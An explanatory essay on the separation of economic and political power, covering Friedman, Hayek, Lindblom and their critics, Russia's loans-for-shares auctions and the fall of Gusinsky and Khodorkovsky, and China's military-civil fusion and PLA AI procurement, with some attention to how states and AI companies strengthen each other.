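# The Separation of Economic and Political Power, and How AI Brings States and Companies Together

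## What separating economic from political power means, and why it is said to be a check

The separation of economic and political power means that the people who hold a society's wealth are not the people who run its government, and that each side can refuse the other's demands. The idea comes mainly from twentieth-century liberal thought, which also supports older separations such as that of church and state. Supporters think it makes citizens safer, because owners who dislike a government can fund its opponents, while the government has courts, taxes and police that no owner controls. Critics answer that the wealthy have always had influence in government, and that large companies have power over people's lives that voters never gave them.

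Artificial intelligence (AI) has revived interest in the separation of economic and political power. A small number of companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable general AI models. Governments regulate these companies and buy from them, and armies use their products. Some governments also own shares in AI companies or want to. Whether governments and these companies can still refuse each other has become a practical question, and most of the terms used to discuss it predate AI.

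### The terms

Economic and political power are separate when different people hold them and each side can refuse the other without being ruined. In a town with this separation, a quarry owner can fund the mayor's opponent in an election and still run the quarry after the opponent loses. The mayor can refuse the owner's request for a new road and stay in office.

Economic and political power are fused, rather than separate, when the same people hold both or when the two sides depend on each other so closely that neither can refuse the other. The first would be true if the quarry's owner were also the mayor. The second would be true if the quarry paid nine-tenths of the town's taxes and sold all its stone to the town, even if nobody held both posts.

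Economic and political power can fuse in a town in two ways. In capture, private wealth comes to direct the state. For example, the owner pays for the campaigns of most councillors, and the council adopts a building plan that his lawyers drafted. In subordination, the state comes to direct private wealth, as when the mayor lets the owner know that his blasting permit depends on whom he hires and where he advertises. The results can look identical from outside because the owner and the mayor now agree about everything, so you need to know some of the history to tell which of them gave way.

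Ordinary regulation does not fuse economic and political power. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Friedrich Hayek (1944) used the rule of law to distinguish regulation from planning. Under the rule of law, a government acts by rules announced beforehand, so that people can foresee how it will use force and plan around it. He compared such rules to the Highway Code, and their opposite to ordering people where to drive. He did not object to state action such as checking weights and measures. But a planning authority, he argued, has to decide how many pigs farmers will rear or which coal mines will operate, and because no general rule can settle such questions, somebody must rank the interests of particular people.

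The same distinction applies to how governments treat companies. An official has little to bargain with when every company above a certain size must report security breaches, but a great deal when he decides case by case which company may export a product or merge with a rival. He may never need to use that leverage, because the companies will try to guess what would please him. Hayek used the word "privilege" only for a right to produce or sell that authority reserves for chosen people. He did not count property that anyone can acquire under the same rules as a privilege, however unequal the result.

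In practice the distinction is less clear. A government that buys aircraft must choose a particular supplier, and a court that breaks up a monopoly acts against one company. A legislature can also write a general-looking rule that only one company happens to meet. The wording of the law is therefore a poor guide, and it is more useful to ask whether the company could have predicted the result from published criteria and whether it can appeal to someone who does not answer to the official who decided. Hayek was stricter and thought that even words like "fair" and "reasonable" in a statute left too much to discretion, but few modern states would meet that standard.

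### The case for separation

The American economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known version of the argument in the first chapter of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He argued that political power tends to concentrate, but that a market can spread economic power among many people, and that this dispersed economic power can then offset political power. In a text that the Hoover Institution publishes, Friedman wrote that if the same people hold both kinds of power, political freedom has only "a frail recourse", the goodwill of the rulers, to protect it.

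Friedman argued that private wealth helps dissenters fund their campaigns, which need money for printing, halls and salaries. If the state owns everything, a dissenter has to persuade officials to pay for an attack on their own government. With private fortunes, he needs to persuade only a few rich people, who need not be typical of their class. Friedman's examples were the radicals Frederick Vanderbilt Field and Corliss Lamont, heirs to American fortunes who supported left-wing causes, and before them Friedrich Engels. Dissenters can also get their books printed by publishers who disagree with them but think the books will sell.

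In the version of his argument reproduced in Liberty Fund's *Friedman on Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman calls competitive capitalism "a necessary though not a sufficient condition" for political freedom. Later debates have often overlooked this distinction. Friedman knew that tsarist Russia and Fascist Italy had private enterprise and little liberty. To refute him, a critic would have to find a society with a large measure of political freedom and nothing like a private market, and Friedman said he could not think of one.

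Hayek based his argument on wages rather than campaign money. When a country's property is divided among many owners, he argued, no single owner decides what a particular person will earn, and a worker who owns nothing can go to another employer. He thought nationalisation creates a power that nobody has in a competitive society, rather than merely transferring the owners' power to the state. He argued that a member of a small religious or racial minority who owns nothing is freer if other members own property and can employ him than if he holds a nominal share in common property. He also argued that a millionaire neighbour has less power over him than the most junior official with a say in whether he may work.

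One of Hayek's chapters opens with Leon Trotsky's line that where the state is the sole employer, opposition means death by slow starvation. Econlib (2009) gives the surrounding passage, which strengthens the point because Trotsky, a communist with no wish to defend private property, was describing something that had happened. Stalin, through the newspaper *Pravda*, had advised local bodies not to give work to expelled Trotskyists.

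Hayek's position was milder than its reputation. He thought that a rich society could guarantee everyone a minimum of food, shelter and clothing, and could organise social insurance, without endangering freedom. He was uneasy about very large public works because businesses might come to depend on the direction and volume of government spending. That worry is more about dependence than about the size of the state, and it applies to a defence contractor as well as to a coal board. In the condensed text that FEE (2015) reprints, he also granted that private wealth can coerce people, but denied that it ever controls the whole of a person's life.

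Friedman and Hayek mostly wanted to protect the market from the state. Michael Walzer, an American political theorist and democratic socialist, also wanted to protect politics from the market, as he argued in "Liberalism and the Art of Separation" (1984). Reiner (2011) sets out Walzer's reasoning in *Political Thought and Political Action*. Walzer credited liberals with drawing walls through social life, such as those between church and state or between the market and the political community, and he thought each wall had created a liberty. On his account, people are both free and equal when doing well in one of these areas does not bring them advantages in the others. For example, a basketball player may grow rich and buy a yacht, but her money should not buy political power, or a better education for her children than other children get.

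By this standard, an official who seizes a business and a magnate who buys an office commit the same kind of wrong, because each uses success in one sphere to gain it in another. Walzer thought that liberals had guarded against the first wrong and neglected the second. They had limited government so successfully that wealth could become tyrannical instead, and could create what he called private government inside the firm. Law & Liberty's *Defending Liberalism through Thick and Thin* quotes his later complaint about "the invasion of the political sphere by wealthy individuals". His remedy was co-operative ownership of companies within a market confined to its own sphere. Neither Friedman nor Hayek would have accepted that remedy, but one can accept Walzer's diagnosis without it.

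### An illustration: how many funders does a dissident need?

Friedman's mechanism depends on the number of potential funders. Suppose a country has *n* wealthy people, and each decides independently, with probability *p*, to fund a certain dissident. Each refuses with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them refuse is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

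| Wealthy people | Chance that each one pays | Chance of at least one funder |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 99.3% |
| 1,000, in fear of reprisal | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1,000 who all decide alike | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In the first row, the dissident almost certainly finds money even though 995 out of every 1,000 rich people want nothing to do with him or her, so the protection doesn't require the average rich person to be brave or enlightened. In the second row, the government has made the rich nervous, perhaps by cancelling one contract, and most of the protection is gone even though the government has confiscated nothing and jailed nobody. At that level of fear, the country would need 50,000 wealthy people instead of 1,000 to bring the dissident's chance of finding money back to 99.3%. In the third row, a few owners dominate the economy, and the dissident has poor odds even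 if the government threatens no one.

The last row applies to any industry in which every company needs the same licence or the same customer. If a thousand owners all look to one ministry before they decide, they are no more of a check on political power than a single owner would be. Private owners can also lose their independence without a ministry's involvement. From 1947, under pressure from Congress, the Hollywood studios agreed not to hire suspected communists. Friedman took comfort from the failure of this blacklist. Producers went on buying scripts under false names, and in 1957 the blacklisted writer Dalton Trumbo won an Academy Award as "Robert Rich". Friedman was right that the market wore the agreement down, but this took more than a decade, and some writers had no salary in the meantime.

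The formula also assumes the same *p* for every dissident, which is unrealistic because rich people will more readily fund someone who wants lower taxes than someone who wants to expropriate them. Friedman's examples of heirs to great fortunes show that some rich people do fund the second kind of dissident, but not that this is common.

### The critics

Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, reversed the argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, managers decide where to build, how much to invest and how many people to employ. Officials cannot command these decisions, but they lose elections when jobs disappear. So governments try to please business even before anyone has lobbied or bribed them. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business, and *From Economic to Political Power* (Khomyanin and Prüfer, 2026) puts the threat of disinvestment or capital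 flight at the centre of it. Friedman counted this same power to refuse as a protection. Which description seems right depends a good deal on whether the company is facing a ruler who wants to silence a critic or an elected government with a programme that most people voted for.

Khomyanin and Prüfer modeled how the threat works when a company supplies infrastructure. A government and a firm both build a network, and the cost of building rises faster than the amount built, so each saves money by leaving part of the work to the other. If the firm's costs are a fraction τ of the government's, it builds 1/(1 + τ) of the network, or two-thirds if its costs are half the government's. The firm's owner then threatens to pull out unless the government allows something it would normally forbid. Citizens without service blame the government, and they can punish it more in a democracy than in an autocracy,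 so a democratic government has more to lose if the firm leaves.

A 2024 dispute between Elon Musk and Brazil's Supreme Court prompted the model. Musk's social network X defied orders to restrict accounts and to appoint a legal representative. The court banned X and froze the assets of Starlink, Musk's satellite internet company, and Musk used Starlink to get around the ban. X eventually complied, and the court lifted the ban that October. A determined state with a functioning court could still win, although it had to freeze a second company's assets to do so.

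One reply to Lindblom is that the influence of business depends on how many firms there are. In research on Latin America that Khomyanin and Prüfer discuss, Castañeda found that business groups have more influence in less diversified economies, where a threat to withhold investment carries more weight. A government can survive the departure of one car maker among twenty. The privileged position that Lindblom describes is strongest where ownership is already concentrated, which is also where Friedman's argument no longer holds.

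Robert Dahl, Lindblom's colleague at Yale, objected that large corporations themselves govern people. They set rules for their employees and punish those who break them, but the employees have no vote. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), Dahl argued that if democracy is justified in the state, it is also justified in the firm. Walzer made a similar argument about Pullman, Illinois, a town that a maker of railway carriages owned outright. He asked why, if nobody may own a town, somebody may own a factory and rule the people in it.

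The usual answer to Dahl's objection is that an employee can leave. Hayek said that people are tied to an owner only by the fact that the owner may offer better terms than anyone else. He conceded, however, that long mass unemployment can feel to many people much like dismissal by a planner, and the answer is also weak for a worker in a company town. Dahl's objection seriously weakens the claim that private power is harmless. It weakens the case for separation less, because Dahl did not want the state to run the firms. He proposed employee-owned firms competing in a market, which would preserve many centres of economic power.

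Another criticism, which goes back at least to the American lawyer Robert Hale in the 1920s, is that property is created by law. The state decides what can be owned, enforces contracts and evicts trespassers, so on this view "private" wealth is a grant of public force, and economic and political power were never separate. The premise is true, and Hayek accepted most of it. He wrote that every state must act and that the term *laissez-faire* is misleading, but he wanted the state to make the rules of ownership without choosing the owners. The criticism still applies where the state does choose them, as it does when it awards a broadcasting licence or a mining concession. People who make their fortunes this way depend on the state from the start, and Russia's oligarchs are the standard example.

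Some democracies have also had large state sectors and stayed free. After 1945 Britain's Labour government nationalised coal, the railways, electricity and steel, yet voters removed it in 1951 and the newspapers stayed in private hands throughout. The Norwegian state is today the largest owner on the Oslo stock exchange, and Norway is among the freest countries. Hayek had warned that once planners impede the market beyond a certain degree, they must extend their controls until these cover everything. Britain instead dropped most of its wartime controls in the 1950s. Hayek's qualifier "a certain degree" leaves room for such cases, but as a forecast for the democracies of his time the warning was wrong.

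The narrower claim still holds, because none of these states was the sole employer or publisher. A British miner who fell out with the coal board could look for work in a private factory. The post-war democracies show that a state can own a good deal before people lose the ability to refuse it, particularly if elections, courts and the press keep working. They offer no evidence about a state that owns nearly everything.

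In *Violence and Social Orders* (2009), Douglass North, John Wallis and Barry Weingast focused on who may form organisations rather than who holds wealth. They argued that for most of recorded history, a coalition of powerful people controlled both politics and the economy. Only its members could form organisations that the law would support, and the profits from this restriction gave them a reason to keep the peace with one another. In what they called an open access order, anyone who meets impersonal conditions may form a company, a party or a union. Competition from new firms then erodes old fortunes, and organised groups can resist a government that tries to shut out its rivals. In the early nineteenth-century United States, for example, a founder commonly needed a special act of the legislature to create a corporation, and politicians traded these charters for support. General incorporation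 laws later let founders incorporate by filling in a form.

This is a better defence of separation than Friedman's, at least against Dahl and Hale. It accepts that the state supplies the legal form of every company, and makes the test whether everyone can get that form on the same terms. It also doesn't require dissenters to rely on rich backers, since a union can raise money from ten thousand small subscriptions. On this view, however, separation looks like a late and unusual achievement that people have to maintain, rather than the natural state of affairs that governments disturb.

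Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained in 2017 why this separation is hard to maintain. As Khomyanin and Prüfer summarise him, powerful firms seek political influence mainly to weaken competition, and weaker competition makes them more powerful. Zingales named this the Medici vicious circle, after the banking family that came to rule Florence, because money buys political power that is then used to make money. In his account, the speed of this cycle depends on factors outside the market, including the media, independent prosecutors and campaign finance rules. This is a problem for Friedman because his offset works only while economic power is dispersed, and the owners who have won in the market have both the motive and the means to end that dispersion.

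The evidence for the circle is mixed. Khomyanin and Prüfer review work by Prat and colleagues, who found a lasting increase in lobbying by American companies and their trade associations after mergers, using data for 1999 to 2017. Shahshahani and McCarty, who also used American lobbying data, found little sign that economic concentration concentrates lobbying or drives smaller firms out of it. Basihos compared 80 countries between 1990 and 2019 and attributed about a quarter of the observed decline in democracy to concentrated market power. Such a large effect is hard to establish from country-level data, because much else changed at the same time. Lobbying expenditure is the easiest thing to count, but it is a weak measure of influence because, as Lindblom argued, the strongest companies hardly need to lobby.

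### Four directions of influence between states and AI companies

Lindblom and Hayek both saw a contest between economic and political power in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that this view fits AI badly, because states and AI companies often make each other stronger. They sort the dealings between states and companies into four modes, according to which side acts and whether the other side's power grows or shrinks.

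States strengthen companies when they subsidise them, shield them from competition law or give them priority access to chips and electricity. The paper's example is the second Trump administration, which revoked its predecessor's order on AI safety and promoted Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. States weaken companies with fines, audits, export controls and, at the extreme, disconnection from the power grid. Its example here is the European Union, whose Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's annual turnover.

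Companies strengthen states when they supply surveillance or weapons, and also when they simply obey the law. Singh and Reuel's example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models censor politically sensitive subjects as the state requires and already run inside government services. Companies weaken states when they defy orders, threaten to relocate or keep the workings of their models secret. The example here is Meta, which owns Facebook. Russian operatives used its platforms to interfere in the 2016 American election, and Russian dissenters used them to speak out until Moscow banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022. The label "weakens the state" therefore covers both what Friedman prized and what Lindblom feared, without distinguishing between them.

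The scheme sorts cases but does not measure how much power changes hands, as Singh and Reuel acknowledge. It also records the direction of an influence but not whether the other side could have declined it. A company that sells software to an army under a contract it was free to refuse and a company that had to hand over the same software both count as strengthening the state, although only the second case is subordination. The two modes in which power grows are more likely to lead to fusion, since neither party has a reason to resist at the time. Singh and Reuel note one version of this as a limit of their model, which is that a state that gains from a company's surveillance tools today may find years later that it cannot govern without them.

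## Russia, 1995–2005: business control of the state, then state control of business

Russia went through both business capture of the state and state subordination of business in about ten years. In the mid-1990s a few businessmen, known as oligarchs, lent money to a cash-strapped government, received stakes in some of the largest state companies and helped re-elect President Boris Yeltsin. After 2000 his successor, Vladimir Putin, took a television channel from one oligarch and an oil company from another, and most of the rest stayed out of opposition politics.

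### Loans for shares

Boris Yeltsin's government had budgeted to raise $1.9 billion from selling state companies in 1995, but by September it had raised about $36 million. Parliament had also banned it from selling stakes in oil companies. The banker Vladimir Potanin suggested that the government get round the ban by borrowing from private lenders and pledging its shares as security.

*"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) describes the scheme. The government auctioned the right to lend it money against a block of shares in a particular company, and the winner managed the shares in trust. If the government had not repaid the loan by September 1996, the lender could auction the shares and keep 30% of any profit. The government never repaid, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves. In total, the government borrowed about $800 million against shares in twelve companies.

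For five of the companies, Treisman compared what the state received with the stock market value of the same shares in October 1995, just before the auctions began.

| Company | Who won the stake | Share of company | Loan | State's total receipts | Market value | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos (oil) | Mikhail Khodorkovsky | 45% | $159m | $160m | $291m | 45% |
| Sibneft (oil) | Boris Berezovsky | 51% | $100m | $107m | $128m | 16% |
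| Norilsk Nickel | Vladimir Potanin | 38% | $170m | $230m | $264m | 13% |
| Surgutneftegaz (oil) | Its own managers | 40% | $88m | $88m | $288m | 69% |
| LUKoil (oil) | Its own managers | 5% | $35m | $41m | $383m | 89% |

The people who ran the auctions often bid in them through front companies. Surgutneftegaz held its auction in the Siberian town of Surgut on a day when the local airport was closed, and the company's own pension fund won. In the Sibneft auction, a bid of $100.3 million beat one of $100.1 million. The Moscow Times' *Auctions End on Contentious Note* reported that each side's bank had guaranteed the other side's bid. More than once, a disqualified bidder tore open his envelope to show an offer tens or hundreds of millions of dollars higher than the winner's.

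Treisman accepts that the auctions looked corrupt, but he thinks the scheme was smaller and less harmful than its reputation suggests. The pledged shares made up 8–10% of the Russian stock market. The managers of LUKoil and Surgutneftegaz got a combined discount of $542 million, compared with $185 million for Khodorkovsky, Berezovsky and Potanin. The buyers also took on large debts and a serious risk of losing everything, because many people expected the Communist candidate, Gennady Zyuganov, to win the 1996 presidential election and cancel the deals. By one account, the investor George Soros told Berezovsky's associate that the Sibneft stake was worth nothing. Once the oligarchs had full control, their companies did well. Between 1999 and 2003, output rose by 62% at the oil companies sold to them and by 15% at three state-owned ones.

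Treisman also points out that governments elsewhere sell state companies below the market price, by an average of 34% in a study of ten emerging markets. But in an ordinary share offering anyone can apply for the discounted shares, while in Russia the discount went to whoever the organisers let bid. The 1995 market prices were also for small parcels of shares, and a controlling block is normally worth more per share. Even if every price had been fair, the government would still have chosen who became an owner.

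### The 1996 election

The timetable gave the lenders a reason to help Yeltsin. They made their loans before the election but could sell the shares only after it, so if the Communists had won, they would probably have lost both the money and the shares. Yegor Gaidar, a former prime minister who disliked the way the auctions were run, thought that Zyuganov might have been unbeatable without the scheme.

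The law limited each candidate's spending to roughly $3 million. No reliable total exists for what Yeltsin's side spent, but most outside estimates are many times that limit. According to the journalist David Hoffman, whose account Treisman cites, the government let the businessmen buy its bonds cheaply, and they may have made a net profit on the campaign. If so, the state was in effect paying for the president's campaign through the businessmen. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned the television channel NTV, also used it to support Yeltsin. Yeltsin won the second round with 54% of the vote to Zyuganov's 40%.

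Treisman doubts that the oligarchs needed a bribe to oppose communism. Gusinsky is good evidence for this, since he opposed it despite having won nothing in the auctions. But the oligarchs' support was conditional. In April 1996, after two senior officials discussed repaying the loans so that the state would keep the shares, the businessmen called on all sides to co-operate and met Zyuganov. After the election, the government could have repaid the $800 million and resold some of the shares for more. Instead, it let the deadline pass and made Potanin a deputy prime minister. Treisman found no concrete allegation of a payoff. He guesses that Yeltsin's aides were too busy trying to keep him alive through heart surgery to confront the lenders.

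Business never fully captured the state. Treisman estimates that the main industrial companies of seven bankers accounted for about 6% of national output, or at most 15% on generous assumptions, although Berezovsky boasted in 1996 that the seven controlled half the economy. Ministers could still refuse an oligarch, though they were attacked in the press for it. In 1997 the government sold a stake in the telephone company Svyazinvest in an honest auction. Gusinsky, who had expected to win, lost to Potanin. Gusinsky and Berezovsky then used their newspapers and television channels to attack the ministers responsible.

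### What the state capture surveys measured

Companies that buy laws leave few records of it, so researchers surveyed them. *Capture al Estado, capture al día* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2001), the Spanish version of "Seize the State, Seize the Day", uses a 1999 survey of managers in 22 formerly communist countries, including 552 in Russia. It distinguishes three ways a company can get what it wants from the state. In administrative corruption, the company pays officials to bend an existing rule. In state capture, it pays them illicitly to write the rule in its favour. A company with influence shapes the rules without paying, because it is large or has old ties to the government.

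The researchers measured capture in two ways. The first was the share of companies that said their business had been directly affected by other people's corruption, including the purchase of parliamentary votes, presidential decrees and court rulings, illegal party funding, and the misuse of central bank money. The second was the share of companies that reported making corrupt payments of this kind themselves. The researchers called these companies captor firms.

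Companies in Russia paid about 2.8% of their revenue in ordinary bribes to officials, slightly less than the 3.0% average for all the countries, yet Russia belonged to the group with high state capture. *State Capture in Transition*, Hellman and Kaufmann's later statement to a South African inquiry, reports that captor firms in such countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms. They were also more than five times as likely to report that their property had become more secure. The business sector as a whole grew less than half as fast as in low-capture countries, and the average company's property was less secure. At any given pace of economic reform, countries with more civil liberties had much less capture.

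The companies that captured the state tended to be new private firms with weak ties to officials, and not all of them belonged to tycoons. They bought advantages to compete with old state enterprises that already had influence.

Hellman, Jones and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Governance, Corruption, and State Capture*, tested whether managers in some countries complain more than managers in others. They compared opinions of the telephone service, for example, with the number of telephone lines per person, and found little bias. However, managers who answer frankly about telephones may still be evasive about buying a decree. The growth figures also don't prove that capture slowed growth, since a weak state may both sell its laws and fail to support business in other ways. The survey's definition of capture covers only illicit payments, so it leaves out much of what made the oligarchs powerful.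 A banker who designs a government scheme or uses his television channel to support the president counts as a captor only if he also makes illicit payments.

### Gusinsky and NTV

Putin became acting president at the end of 1999 and won the election of March 2000. In July he told a meeting of business leaders that they had largely built the state themselves, through political structures they controlled, as Hellman and Kaufmann recount in *Confronting the Challenge of State Capture in Transition Economies* (2001). According to press reports, he also offered them a bargain that let them keep their companies if they stayed out of politics. No written version is known. If the reports are right, the businessmen now held their property only as long as Putin approved of their behaviour.

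By then they had seen what happened to Vladimir Gusinsky, whose company Media Most owned NTV. The channel had criticised the war in Chechnya and backed Putin's rivals, and Media Most owed money to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas monopoly. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Gusinskiy v. Russia* (2004) recounts the events. On 13 June 2000 prosecutors jailed Gusinsky on suspicion of fraud. While he was in prison, the acting press minister, Mikhail Lesin, offered to drop the charges if he sold Media Most to Gazprom at a price Gazprom would set. Gusinsky signed the agreement on 20 July. An annex, which Lesin also signed, provided for an end to the prosecution and barred public statements that would discredit state institutions. Six days later the investigator closed the case, citing the "voluntary" transfer of shares as a sign of repentance. Gusinsky left Russia the same day.

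Media Most then refused to carry out the agreement, saying Gusinsky had signed under duress. Gazprom asked prosecutors to look into the company's loans, which Gazprom had guaranteed, and they brought new charges against Gusinsky. A Spanish court refused to extradite him in April 2001, but Gazprom took control of NTV that month and replaced its management. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that Gusinsky's detention had been unlawful and that the authorities had used it to make him sell.

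*Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) gives an unusually good estimate of how much NTV had helped the opposition. It studies the parliamentary election of December 1999, when NTV was the only national channel independent of the government and about three-quarters of Russians could receive it. After adjustment for measurable differences between areas, access to the signal was close to random, so comparing votes in areas with and without NTV was almost like running a randomized experiment.

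Where people could receive NTV, the vote for Unity, the government party, was 8.9 percentage points lower, the combined vote for the main opposition parties was 6.3 points higher and turnout was 3.8 points lower. Unity won about 23% nationally. If the effect was the same everywhere, Unity would have gained another 6.7 points (three-quarters of 8.9) without NTV and won about 30%. This is a rough estimate, and because Unity was only three months old, a channel might shift fewer votes on a party that people already knew. The estimate would also be wrong if areas with the signal differed politically in some unmeasured way. Survey data on individuals partly address this problem, because NTV viewers were more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had the same voting intentions a month earlier.

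The result supports Friedman's argument that private wealth can pay for dissent, because no state channel offered similar coverage. It does not show that NTV made voters better informed. Gusinsky had his own interests, and NTV campaigned for the government in 1996, attacked its ministers in 1997 after he lost an auction, and opposed it in 1999. NTV was also not financially independent, since it relied on loans guaranteed by a state-controlled company. Because NTV was the only channel of its kind in the country, the government needed to defeat only one owner.

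### Khodorkovsky and Yukos

By 2003 Khodorkovsky was Russia's richest man. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2006) put his wealth at $24.4 billion, about twice that of the next person on its list. He was using that wealth to fund several opposition parties, as Friedman hoped rich people would. He was also using it, through Yukos, to lobby members of parliament against higher oil taxes, as Lindblom feared they would.

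In June 2003 prosecutors opened a criminal case over the 1994 sale of 20% of the mining company Apatit. Police arrested Khodorkovsky that October on charges of fraud and tax evasion. The tax authorities then claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos and, to collect it, auctioned its main production unit, Yuganskneftegaz, in December 2004. A Yukos executive asked a court in Houston to stop banks from financing the sale, but it went ahead. An unknown company bought the unit for about $9.4 billion, and the state oil company Rosneft acquired that company within days. A bank hired by the government had valued the unit at roughly $15–17 billion, so the state got a discount of more than a third, close to the discount Khodorkovsky got on Yukos in 1995. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and The Moscow Times' *European Court of Human Rights Delays 100Bln Yukos Case* (2011) mentions Rosneft and Gazprom as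 the buyers of its assets.

Many people saw Khodorkovsky's arrest as punishment for challenging Putin. *Court Finds Violations in Khodorkovsky Case* (Kravtsova, 2013) reports that the European Court found many violations of his rights but no political motive. In a separate ruling on Yukos, the Court accepted most of the tax claims but held that the state had enforced them disproportionately. These findings do not settle the question of motive, because the Court requires very strong proof of an improper one. Khodorkovsky had nothing comparable to Gusinsky's document, which a minister had signed. It is quite possible that Yukos had evaded taxes and that the government pursued it, rather than other companies with similar schemes, because of its owner's politics.

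### Whether capture made subordination easier

Some people think little was lost, because the oligarchs had taken public property, used it to buy laws and elections, and were a poor check on anybody. They add that an elected president was right to break them. Guriev and Rachinsky also give the opposite view, that the oligarchs were the only counterweight to a predatory bureaucracy. Most Russians seem to have been closer to the first view. In a poll in the summer of 2003, about three-quarters wanted the government to revise the results of privatisation, at least in part. Putin won re-election in March 2004 with 71% of the vote, five months after Khodorkovsky's arrest. But voters by then saw little of the other side on television, so that result is weaker evidence of what they would have thought after an open debate.

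Potanin later called the loans-for-shares scheme "my PR disaster", according to Mining Journal's *'Loans for shares' scheme helped create the oligarchs in 1990s Russia*, though he still thought it unfair to treat the deals as evil. Better publicity would have done little to help, because people had seen the rigged auctions for themselves.

Gusinsky, Berezovsky and Khodorkovsky all fell after using their money or their media against the president. The public's dislike of the oligarchs doesn't explain why they fell and others didn't. Gusinsky won nothing in loans for shares but lost his company and went into exile, while Potanin, who designed the scheme, kept Norilsk Nickel. Berezovsky had helped Putin to power, but left Russia in 2000 after turning against him. A state can also subordinate business owners who never controlled it, as China later did when it disciplined entrepreneurs who had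 founded their own companies.

But capture probably made it much easier for the state to take control of business. After the 1990s almost every large Russian fortune had some irregular sale or tax scheme behind it, so prosecutors could open a plausible case against any owner, as they did with Apatit. Owners could not expect the public to defend them, and they had done little to build courts that would. The survey results on property rights fit this explanation. Captor firms had bought security for themselves while everyone else's property stayed insecure, and when officials withdrew that protection, the owners had no general rule to appeal to.

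The oligarchs' defeat did not end state capture in Russia. When the World Bank repeated some of the survey questions in 2011, the share of Russian companies reporting a major or decisive effect from payments to influence laws and regulations had doubled since 2005 for payments to local and regional officials, and tripled on two questions about federal officials.

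## China's military-civil fusion in AI

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military research, industry and procurement so that the armed forces can use technology from civilian companies and universities. Owners usually keep their companies under this policy, unlike in Russia, where the state took control of NTV and Yukos by taking them from their owners. It is disputed whether the Chinese owners could refuse to work with the military.

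### Where the policy came from

Chinese leaders have tried to link the civilian and defence sectors since the end of the Mao era, at first mainly to benefit the civilian economy. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. President Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Xi Jinping wanted civilian technology to strengthen the military and state arms makers to face outside competition, and he declared the policy a national strategy in 2015. In January 2017 the Communist Party's Politburo set up a central commission, chaired by Xi, to run it. The commission outranked the ministries and provinces that had to carry out the policy.

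Universities sign research agreements with arms makers and run laboratories with them. Tsinghua University, for example, has agreements with two state-owned missile and space groups. The military advertises some of its purchases online so that civilian companies can bid, and officials write common technical standards so that civilian parts fit military equipment. State funds and local governments invest in promising suppliers. The Decoder, a technology news site, also mentions subsidies and tax incentives for civilian firms that adapt their products for military use.

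China's National Security Law of 2015 also obliges citizens and organisations to give necessary support to the police, the security services and the relevant military bodies, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 has a similar clause for intelligence work. Under the National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, the state can requisition private equipment and premises once it orders a mobilisation, though it must compensate the owners. None of these laws plainly requires a company to bid for a routine software contract in peacetime. But "necessary support" could cover a great deal, and a company that disagreed with an official's reading of it would have to argue its case in courts that the Communist Party controls.

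Chinese officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often, at least in public, and speak instead of an "integrated national strategic system". McFaul and colleagues find the reasons unclear but think the policy's goals have stayed the same. One plausible reason is that Washington had begun to treat any link to military-civil fusion as grounds for restrictions, which made the phrase a liability for Chinese companies abroad.

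### Who wins the military's AI contracts

The best public evidence on who supplies China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comes from the same study. Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for a long list of Chinese terms, then used a second set of keywords and one of OpenAI's models to check separately whether each contract was AI-related. A person decided when the two results disagreed. Their broad definition of "AI-related" included drones, virtual-reality training and data processing as well as language models, but excluded medical systems.

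In all, 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders, and 1,560 won at least one contract. The researchers classified only the 338 that won at least two. They counted a company as state-owned if it described itself that way. They put universities and research institutes in a second class and called every other company a "nontraditional vendor", meaning it reported no state ownership.

| Class of supplier | Suppliers | Contracts | Share of contracts | Disclosed value | Share of value | Average value |
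|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | 26% | $242.9m | 63% | $747,340 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | 26% | $43.4m | 11% | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | 48% | $100.8m | 26% | $170,048 |

The figure of 410 is an estimate based on the average value of state-owned companies' contracts and the proportion of their notices that included a value. More than a third of the notices for research institutes included no value, so the institutes' share of the money is probably underestimated.

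The private firms won nearly half of the contracts, but only about a quarter of the money. The biggest winners were established suppliers, and eleven of the top fifteen were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radar and command systems, won 90 contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates won 92, and seven universities with close military links, known as the Seven Sons of National Defence, won 114 between them. The speech-recognition company iFlytek Digital was the only private vendor to win at least 20.

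Some universities without a military background also won several contracts, including Shanghai Jiao Tong University with 15 and Tsinghua with seven. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes a Shanghai Jiao Tong project for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors to weapons at sea. Six days after the university's study of the idea, the military announced a contract to build it.

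Among organisations that had won at least two contracts, state-owned companies won 63% of the contracts they bid for, while research institutes and private vendors each won 61%. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that state-owned companies face real competition, at least for the contracts in their data. The evidence is limited because the calculation leaves out companies that bid many times and never won, and because the notices name no more than three bidders each.

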